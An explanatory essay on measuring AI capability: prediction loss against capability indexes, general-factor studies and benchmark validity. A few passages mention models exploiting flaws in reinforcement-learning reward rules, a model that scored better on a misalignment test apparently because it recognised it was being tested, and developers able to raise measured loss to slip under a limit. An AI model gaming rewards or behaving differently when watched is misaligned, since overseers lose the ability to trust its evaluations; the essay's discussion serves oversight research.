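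In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tested this idea on models with public weights. He measured their loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main result was about the same with each. This makes Ord's objection less likely to be important, but it could still apply to OpenAI, whose mix of training data may have changed differently.

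Mowshowitz mentions on thezvi that the tokenizer may have changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could also affect the comparison. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would have been 0.958 in the new units. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would then be 0.054 instead of 0.006. An error like this could make the improvement from 2023 to 2025 look smaller than it was, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

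Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's overall shape is an artefact, although he notes that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. A small set makes each value less certain, and because all the models were tested on the same code, a few unusual files could affect the whole curve.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan agreed that loss is useful, calling it "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also considers it a much better measure of ability than the total computing power used in training, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same computation. But he argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development: it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can easily manipulate it, and limiting it would push them towards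 more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to show what loss does not measure. The table gives some of the figures that 机器之心 reports from his charts.

| Model | Prediction loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
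| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The identical losses suggest that OpenAI built o1 on the same base model as GPT-4o. If so, the whole difference in score comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining and from o1's written reasoning. The three Claude Sonnet models also share a loss, but their scores differ by 10.5 points.

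GPT-4.5 has a lower prediction loss than o3, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the other measure. A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Companies test their own models more favourably than other companies' models, so comparisons between the two companies' index scores are less reliable. Anthropic ran Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public. This doesn't affect the comparisons above, which are between models from the same company.

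The table also shows why loss can seem a good guide over a longer period. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.143 and the index rose by 49 points. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) finds it fascinating how well loss still correlates with perceived performance. His account is close to the view that loss indicates a model's potential. He thinks pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge by giving it tools and files to work with.

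### How much improvement happens at a fixed loss

GPT-4o and o1 are only two models, and someone could have picked them because they make the point so well. Ivanov estimated the effect across a larger group. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion weights. He measured the loss of the base model behind each one, adjusted for its tokenizer, and fitted the equation

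$$\text{index score} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}.$$

The number $c$ estimates how many points higher a model scores than one released a year earlier whose base model has the same loss. The estimate was 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0.

Ivanov then used Epoch AI's method to estimate how fast the best open models were improving overall, with loss allowed to fall, and found a trend of 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52 percent, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. By this estimate, about half of the rate of progress would remain if base models stopped getting better at prediction.

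The equation fitted well. Loss and release date together accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores (an R-squared of 0.90), but this figure doesn't show how much loss would account for on its own. Newer models also tend to have lower losses, so with only 19 models it is hard to separate the effect of loss from that of time. Ivanov tried leaving out some of the data. The estimate moved more when he used models from only one developer, but 52 percent was always within the margin of error.

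The release date is also a proxy for everything besides loss that changed over the period. Developers improved reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer, but they may also have trained more on tasks that resemble the benchmarks in the index, as Alibaba apparently did with the early Qwen models. Some of the 6.9 points could therefore reflect better preparation for tests.

On the other hand, the data include only reasoning models, so they leave out the initial jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, which produced the gap between GPT-4o and o1. An estimate that covered 2024 might have found a larger gain at a fixed loss.

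Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress if his result carries over to the leading companies' models, which he says is "far from given". Those companies spend far more on post-training than most developers of open models do. If a limit stopped them from improving their base models, they would probably move researchers and computing power to post-training, and progress at a fixed loss would then be faster than in his data.

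### Why companies' losses aren't comparable

Losses measured on different test sets can't be compared directly. Anthropic's Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's test code, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's in late 2026. Claude 1's lower loss doesn't make it a better predictor than a model released more than three years later.

Differences between tokenizers may account for some of this, and companies could remove that part of the problem by publishing bits per character. The test text is harder to standardise. Some code is so repetitive that any model will predict it well. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, and neither has shown how predictable it is. They have good reason to keep it private, because public text tends to end up in training data, but a company can hardly give its private code to a competitor for testing.

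oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that, for this reason, only the slopes of the companies' curves are comparable. Even that works better for some questions than for others. Comparing the slopes can show whether both companies' progress sped up at the same time. It can't show which company is improving faster, because a drop of 0.01 is a larger achievement on code that is already easy to predict. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

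Huang et al. and Ivanov avoided the problem by testing every model on the same newly collected text, which was possible because anyone can download the models they studied. OpenAI and Anthropic don't let the public download their leading base models, but both have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. Those evaluators could run the same new text through both companies' models and publish only the results.

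### How developers could manipulate loss

A company can advertise a lower loss by training on more text like the test set. If it faces a limit based on loss, it instead has an incentive to make a strong model look like a poor predictor. Kaplan worries that doing this is easy and costs almost nothing.

A crude way to raise a model's loss without changing what it can do is to add a symbol to the vocabulary that never occurs in real text and have the model always give it half of the probability. This halves the probability of every real token, which raises the loss by the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would go from 0.761 to 1.454, worse than GPT-3.5's. The program can ignore the extra symbol when the model writes, so the output is exactly the same as before. Ivanov gives an even simpler example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any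 text that contains a Z, but it can be as capable as you like at everything else.

Auditors would notice tricks like these, but the methods that Kaplan lists are harder to distinguish from ordinary engineering choices. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, and they can change that schedule. They can also add other training goals alongside next-token prediction, or replace it with a different method, such as one that fills in a whole passage gradually instead of writing it from left to right. Or they can leave the test text in a format that the model isn't used to. According to Kaplan, all of these can raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning.

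This can happen without a company intending to cheat. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so once a low loss brings restrictions, engineers have little reason to choose a training method that produces one. Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to push down, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. An index is easier to push up, though, as the Qwen models show. An index is therefore a safer basis for a limit than loss is, although it is less trustworthy in an advertisement.

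### What a limit would encourage

Even an honest company would respond to a limit on loss by looking for progress elsewhere. Kaplan expects companies to use smaller, cheaper base models and apply much more reinforcement learning to them. They might also move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where a limit on pretraining loss wouldn't cover it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

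Kaplan thinks that this shift could make AI less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with a rule for rewarding the model. If a rule has a flaw, intensive training teaches the model to exploit it. He offers early evidence that larger base models can be safer. Four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time took an automated test for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. From the smallest base model to the largest, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better. He admits that the best-scoring model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it normally would.

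Kaplan accepts Pachocki's point that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring as base models improve, but he expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. He would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models' abilities, tests of whether the models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Post-training gains and creativity

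The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is good evidence that loss misses gains from post-training, but much weaker evidence that it misses creativity. The 15.5-point difference in benchmark results may or may not reflect greater creativity, because a model can answer more questions correctly by checking its arithmetic, or by trying a second standard method when the first fails, without having any more original ideas.

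The mathematical results of 2026 could mean that prediction matters more for original work than the indexes imply, but their timing can't settle the question. At OpenAI, the results came in large numbers only after loss had fallen, and not during the earlier period when reasoning models were improving and loss was flat. But GPT-6.2 Astra also scores 27 points higher on the index than o3 and has more advanced post-training, so the discoveries may have depended on those improvements rather than on the lower loss.

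GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so they would be a good pair for a direct comparison of creative work. If experts who didn't know which model had produced each piece found o1's work clearly more original and valuable, then loss would fail to reflect creative gains too. If they found no difference, loss would have been a better guide to creativity than the index.

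## Do different tests rise together enough to justify one score?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and their scores rise together more closely than people's scores on different intelligence tests do. This correlation is enough to justify summarizing benchmark results with a single number. It doesn't show that models have one underlying ability, and it can't show whether creativity rises with benchmark scores, because these benchmarks don't measure creativity directly.

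### Spearman's general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Among the schoolchildren he studied, those with good marks in Classics also tended to have good marks in mathematics and to be better at telling musical notes apart. Later researchers found the same pattern with many other tests and in many cultures. The correlation between two tests of mental ability averages about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spearman explained the pattern by proposing that every test draws on a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, as well as on abilities specific to that test.

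The general factor is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of this tendency to rise together. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in AI. They collected scores for 591 models on 12 tests from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The table gives the correlations among four of the tests. In HellaSwag, a model picks which of four endings best fits an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away. The history test has questions about passages from US history, GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and the algebra test also covers statistics.

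| | HellaSwag | History | GSM8K | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| History | 0.82 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Algebra | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1 |

We can measure how much one number captures by rescaling each test to have a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely scores are spread) and adding up each model's four scores. The variance of these totals equals the sum of all 16 numbers in the table, which is 12.52. It would be 4 if the tests were unrelated and 16 if they were perfectly correlated. The total therefore accounts for 12.52/16, or 78 percent, of the variance in the four scores. Principal component analysis finds the test weights that make this share as large as possible. Here they are nearly equal, and the share is still 78 percent.

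Even so, a single factor can't explain all the correlations. If it did, each correlation would be the product of two numbers, one for each test, measuring how strongly that test depends on the factor. Splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations would then give the same answer for every split. Pairing HellaSwag with history and GSM8K with algebra gives 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.66. Pairing HellaSwag with GSM8K and history with algebra gives 0.58 × 0.78 = 0.45, and the remaining split gives 0.61 × 0.67 = 0.41. The answers differ because the two reading tests have something extra in common, and so do the two mathematics tests.

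Ilić and Gignac also found that a single factor fitted all 12 tests badly, so they added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and let three pairs of very similar tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. This model treats the smaller factor as unrelated to the general one, which *AI Cartography* (2026) considers unlikely to be true of human abilities. The general factor then accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73.

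Part of that difference arises because people get tired and lose concentration, which adds random error to their scores and lowers the correlations. A model can answer all 10,042 HellaSwag questions without tiring. But when Ilić and Gignac looked only at tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was still 0.63. Their tests were also more alike than those in a full human intelligence test, and none measured spatial ability. The verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence tests are a fairer comparison, and their correlations with one another average 0.55 to 0.60.

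### Studies of newer models

Researchers have since repeated the exercise with newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten widely cited benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance the first factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
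| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which counts all the variance in the scores, while the other studies used factor analysis, which counts only the variance that tests share and so tends to give lower figures. The number of tests also matters, since even five unrelated tests would give a figure of 20 percent. The typical correlation between tests is easier to compare. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

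An earlier study found weaker links between abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues identified three factors in 2023, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated only moderately with the other two, at 0.43 and 0.51, but the study covered just 29 models.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in benchmark scores that a general factor didn't explain. The first component, the general factor, accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark contributed positively to it. Models scored high on a second component if they were good at office tasks and operating a computer but worse at visual tests and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers on this component were all Claude models and the five lowest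 were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, and Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores. However, the component has some later support. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their overall scores would predict, and that earlier generations did worse than predicted at mathematics. The mathematics gap was less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

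Krakauer thinks that models are becoming more specialised. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance on four benchmarks. Among four models released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived, it explained 64 percent. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend. He also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because the subtraction alone would produce an average of about −0.25 with five equally weighted tests.

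### Why one factor doesn't prove one ability

The simplest explanation for a strong general factor is that models have a general ability and use it on every test. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" possibility. Early language models are evidence for it, because they learned only to predict ordinary web text yet overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. But other causes would produce much the same correlations.

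One possible reason scores on different tests rise together is that a model built with more computing power and data may improve at many unrelated things. Larger towns likewise have more schools and more restaurants than smaller ones, though the two don't come from a single urban ability. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of weights.

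Krakauer tested how much of the factor comes from newer models being better at everything. He subtracted each benchmark's average rise over time, to compare each model with what would be expected for its release date. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so the passage of time explains some of the factor but not most of it. But the correction doesn't remove differences between models released at the same time, such as one company having a much larger budget than another.

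Tests can also correlate because they draw on some of the same skills. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument against Spearman in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will have about 36 skills in common, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Across ten such tests, the first component would account for 64 percent of the variance, even though none of the 100 skills is a general ability.

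Or the abilities may start out separate and strengthen one another. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this explanation of human intelligence in 2006. A child with a good memory learns words faster, and a larger vocabulary then makes stories easier to remember. After years of this, children who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, even though the abilities have no common source. The same could happen in a language model if learning to follow computer code made it better at following logical arguments.

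Epoch AI suggests an explanation specific to AI, which it calls the "contingent" possibility. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on many abilities at once. Scores would then rise together even if each ability took entirely separate work. Claudiness is slight evidence for this, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't become equally good at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would need less of it if improvement in one area reliably spread to the rest.

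The general factor also depends on which tests researchers include. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75 percent figure partly as a criticism of current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. If nine of ten tests involve answering written questions, the general factor will mostly reflect skill at answering written questions. *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, addresses this problem by checking question by question which abilities a benchmark measures.

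These explanations can all be partly true, and choosing between them matters less for summarizing benchmark results than for predicting an ability that nobody has tested. If there is a deep general ability, a model with a higher score should be better at almost everything, probably including creative work. If developers are improving abilities one at a time, creative work may improve only when they train for it. Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark of something unusual, to see whether scores on it still follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily pick a suitable benchmark, though, because they don't know what a model was trained on.

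### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Factor studies mostly need models that have taken the same tests. An index that covers many years can't require this, because a test that is hard enough for current models would give every early model a score of zero. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI adapted for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), estimates the abilities of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. It predicts each score with the equation

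$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

- $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$.
- $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep. If they range from easy to very hard, it is shallow.
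- $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every predicted score between 0 and 100 percent.

Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 1, and X has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not taken | −1 |
| B | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 3 |

B scores 50 percent on X, so its ability is 0. It scores 12 percent on Y, so Y's difficulty is 2 units above B's ability. C scores 73 percent on Y, so its ability is 1 unit above Y's difficulty, at 3. A scores 27 percent on X, so its ability is −1. C is therefore 4 units above A, but the comparison depends entirely on B because A and C have no test in common.

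With real data, a computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the actual ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Unlike Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), they didn't assume any relationship between a model's training computation and its performance. Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the equation. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method estimates uncertainty better. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models.

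The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as in the Celsius scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so ten points is half the distance between those two models. When the index came out, ten points also corresponded to roughly a fourfold increase in METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time.

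A ten-point gain in the overall score raises benchmark scores by different amounts, depending on the benchmark's slope and the model's starting score. With a slope of 0.1 per point, the gain would take a model from 50 to 73 percent, or from 90 to 96 percent. With a slope of 0.05, it would take a model from 50 to 62 percent.

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model's abilities, and that they assumed it could for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their equation accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation. Their ability estimates also accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. This is evidence that combining tests predicts better than a typical test alone, at least for software tasks.

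The METR Capability Index has a narrower purpose than Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, widely used and economically valuable, while *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates abilities that could help speed up AI research. A model could therefore improve a great deal on Epoch AI's index by getting better at something that matters little for METR's purpose. If the two indexes rise together, that is some evidence of broad improvement, but neither was designed to test whether a model can write an original novel.

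### Whether every point is worth the same

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Claims about the speed of progress depend on this. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of the acceleration, based on Anthropic's version of the index. If points are easier to gain at the top of the scale than lower down, some of that acceleration isn't real.

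The test results don't guarantee that the points are equal in size. Their spacing comes from the S-shaped curve, on which going from 50 to 73 percent is the same improvement as going from 73 to 88. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. If each benchmark could have its own curve, the results would establish only the order of the models. IQ has the same problem. Psychologists set its points so that people's scores follow a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by convention. The psychologist Joel Michell has long criticised his field for assuming that mental traits come in equal units without testing the assumption.

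A measure with natural units doesn't avoid the problem. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If each extra minute meant the same gain in ability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. Taking logarithms counts each doubling equally, but doublings aren't equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

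Even equal increases in the number of questions answered correctly might not reflect equal increases in ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50 percent better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. The two extra marks could reflect a small or large difference in skill, depending on the questions.

Some conclusions hold even if points on the scale don't all represent the same amount of improvement. If points gradually represent less improvement as scores rise, they still represent nearly the same amount just before and just after a sudden change in the trend, because the models' scores are nearly the same. A sudden doubling in the speed of progress on one scale is therefore also a doubling on any smoothly stretched version of it. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup is less secure because it compares trends over many months. But for unequal points to account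 for the whole speedup, a point gained since October 2025 would have to represent only about half as much improvement as an earlier one.

This reply fails if the scale changes abruptly at the same time as the trend. That may have happened in 2024, when reasoning models arrived together with many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the areas where those models were strongest. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in its index, in the logarithm of METR's time horizon and in a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not in a fourth measure, the single benchmark WeirdML. A change in the mix of tests could have affected all three measures that showed acceleration, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would normally be.

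Many comparisons are valid even if a point doesn't represent the same gain everywhere on the scale. The finding that o3 scores higher than GPT-4.5 despite a worse prediction loss depends only on which model ranks higher on each measure. Ivanov estimates that about half of recent progress occurred at a fixed loss. This estimate comes from dividing one rate by another over the same range of scores, so unequal points should affect both rates similarly.

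### What the general factor can't show about creativity

Factor analysis can only summarize correlations among the tests researchers include. The first component of the four tests above would account for 78 percent of their variance whether or not creativity rose with those tests. A strong factor among tests whose questions each have one right answer therefore can't show whether creativity is part of that factor.

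Even adding a creativity test might not make the problem obvious. If the creativity test were unrelated to the other four tests, the first component would still account for 63 percent of the variance in all five, more than the general factor usually does in people. A reader who saw only that percentage might conclude that one number summarized all five abilities well, although it would contain no information about creativity. If the creativity test had a correlation of 0.7 with each of the others, the share would be about 77 percent. Checking how strongly the creativity test itself correlates with the first component would distinguish the two cases.

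Epoch AI's index makes this harder to check because it includes only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests such as WebDev Arena, where people choose which of two models' websites they prefer. Human judgement is the usual way to assess work that has no single right answer, although preferring a website isn't the same as judging it creative.

The index might still reflect some creativity in solving problems. It includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and solving one may require an approach that is new to the model. But a model gets the same credit for an elegant new method as for a long standard calculation that reaches the same answer, and it gets no credit for an interesting approach that ends in a wrong answer.

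A better study would have the same models produce several kinds of creative work, such as stories, designs and research questions, and have experts judge how original and valuable each piece was. If the general factor explained how these results correlated with one another and with ordinary benchmarks, there would be little reason to give creativity its own score. But if the creative tasks had something extra in common, as the two reading tests did in the example, that would be evidence of a separate creative ability, unless it only reflected the judges' preference for a particular style of writing.

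## What makes a capability score valid, and do AI benchmarks meet that standard?

Benchmark scores tend to rise together, but that doesn't establish what they mean. A score's validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of it. AI benchmarks often support narrow conclusions, such as that one model is better than another at school arithmetic. They seldom support conclusions about reasoning or intelligence in general, and their support for conclusions about creativity is even weaker.

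### Constructs and the evidence for them

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should check before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, defined a construct in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) as an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists suppose people have and expect test performance to reflect.

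The simplest way to support a test is to compare its scores with an outcome the tester cares about. An employer who finds that people good at arranging blocks make good workers can use a block test without being interested in blocks. If a test covers a known range of tasks, its designer can instead draw questions systematically from that range, as a teacher might pick spelling words at random from the year's list. Construct validation is for qualities like intelligence and creativity, which have no fully adequate outcome to compare scores with and no agreed range of tasks to sample.

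Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. But if a psychologist says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. Ambition becomes a poor explanation if the scores also have a correlation of 0.45 with how tense friends think the students are, and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire, but almost none with social class or career aims.

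Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of expected and observed relationships a nomological network. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends the same approach for language models. It lets researchers test claims about a model's reasoning without first settling whether reasoning "really exists" inside it.

A benchmark's validity depends on how its scores differ from those of other tests as well as how they agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Current benchmarks separate abilities only slightly, since Epoch AI found that benchmark scores agree almost as closely across categories as within them.

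Agreement between benchmarks can also mislead. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, describes a hypothetical benchmark called IntelliBench. Its makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. If those other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the agreement is evidence that IntelliBench doesn't either. Benchmarks therefore need to be checked against something other than each other, which for creativity would be creative work.

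### Messick's two threats to validity

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick restated his 1989 view that validity belongs to the interpretations and uses of a score, not to the test itself. A vocabulary test might work well for placing students in a language class but poorly for choosing engineers, so its validity depends on how the scores are used. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), he also called validity "a matter of degree", which new findings can raise or lower.

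Samuel Messick described two main threats to validity, and thought that both affect every test to some extent. Construct underrepresentation means that a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure, as a driving test held entirely in an empty car park would. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also depend on something the test is not meant to measure. For example, a history exam in difficult English partly measures reading, so poor readers get scores that are too low for their knowledge of history. Irrelevant influences can also raise scores. A musician who has practised a piece for years will play it well in a sight-reading test, even without being good at sight-reading.

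Prediction loss has two problems as a measure of intelligence. It doesn't measure the ability to choose what to investigate, and changing the tokenizer can change the loss without changing what the model has learned.

The objection that benchmarks miss creativity is about underrepresentation, and its fairness depends on what someone concludes from the score. A school arithmetic test can leave out poetry without misrepresenting arithmetic. But if a company presents an index as a measure of general intelligence, and creativity is a feature of human intelligence in general, as Boden holds, an index that leaves out creativity omits part of what it is supposed to measure.

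Adding a creativity test would widen the coverage but could let more irrelevant factors affect the score. If the judges preferred long answers, for instance, the new score would partly measure length. It can also be hard to decide which factors are irrelevant. Messick notes that skill at explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power".

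### Can a finite benchmark stand for general ability?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

Raji and colleagues compared this museum to two benchmarks that researchers treated as milestones on the way to general-purpose AI. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which one of its creators called an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a set of English-language tasks. Any such dataset is finite, and its makers choose its contents for a particular purpose and setting. Raji and colleagues concluded that no dataset can represent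 general ability, although they accepted that benchmarks are useful. Benchmarking of this kind spread in the 1980s through speech recognition and machine translation, where the tests closely resembled the work the systems were built to do.

A benchmark's finite size is a weak objection on its own. A poll of 1,000 voters can represent millions, because pollsters know who the voters are and can choose among them at random. The stronger part of Raji and colleagues' argument is that nobody has a list of all the tasks that require intelligence, and benchmark designers often use whatever tasks are available. Legg and Hutter's formula specifies a complete set of tasks, but nobody can compute the resulting score. Creative tasks are even harder to list, because some creative work consists of finding a task that nobody had thought of.

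A designer can still be explicit about what a test leaves out. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) recommend defining a broad concept precisely before designing a test and producing scores. They found that AI researchers tend to skip the definition and go straight from the concept to the test. Defining creativity would include deciding whether an idea must be new to the model or new to history, and who judges its value. Two teams that skip this step could both publish "creativity benchmarks" that measure different things.

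### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how common such problems are. They searched 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for mentions of benchmarks and language models, and found 2,189. A language model helped to screen these, and human reviewers read the 522 that remained, keeping 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The 29 reviewers, all experts in the field, recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks and scoring it used, and what its designers concluded.

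| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence or argument for validity | 53.4% |
| Used statistical tests or reported uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used human ratings for at least some answers | 13.0% |

Nearly every paper had a weakness. Almost half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Many designers also chose questions for convenience. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

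The figures on scoring methods matter most for creativity. About 41 percent of the benchmarks used exact matching alone, which credits an answer only if it matches the key. Only eight (1.8 percent) relied entirely on human ratings.

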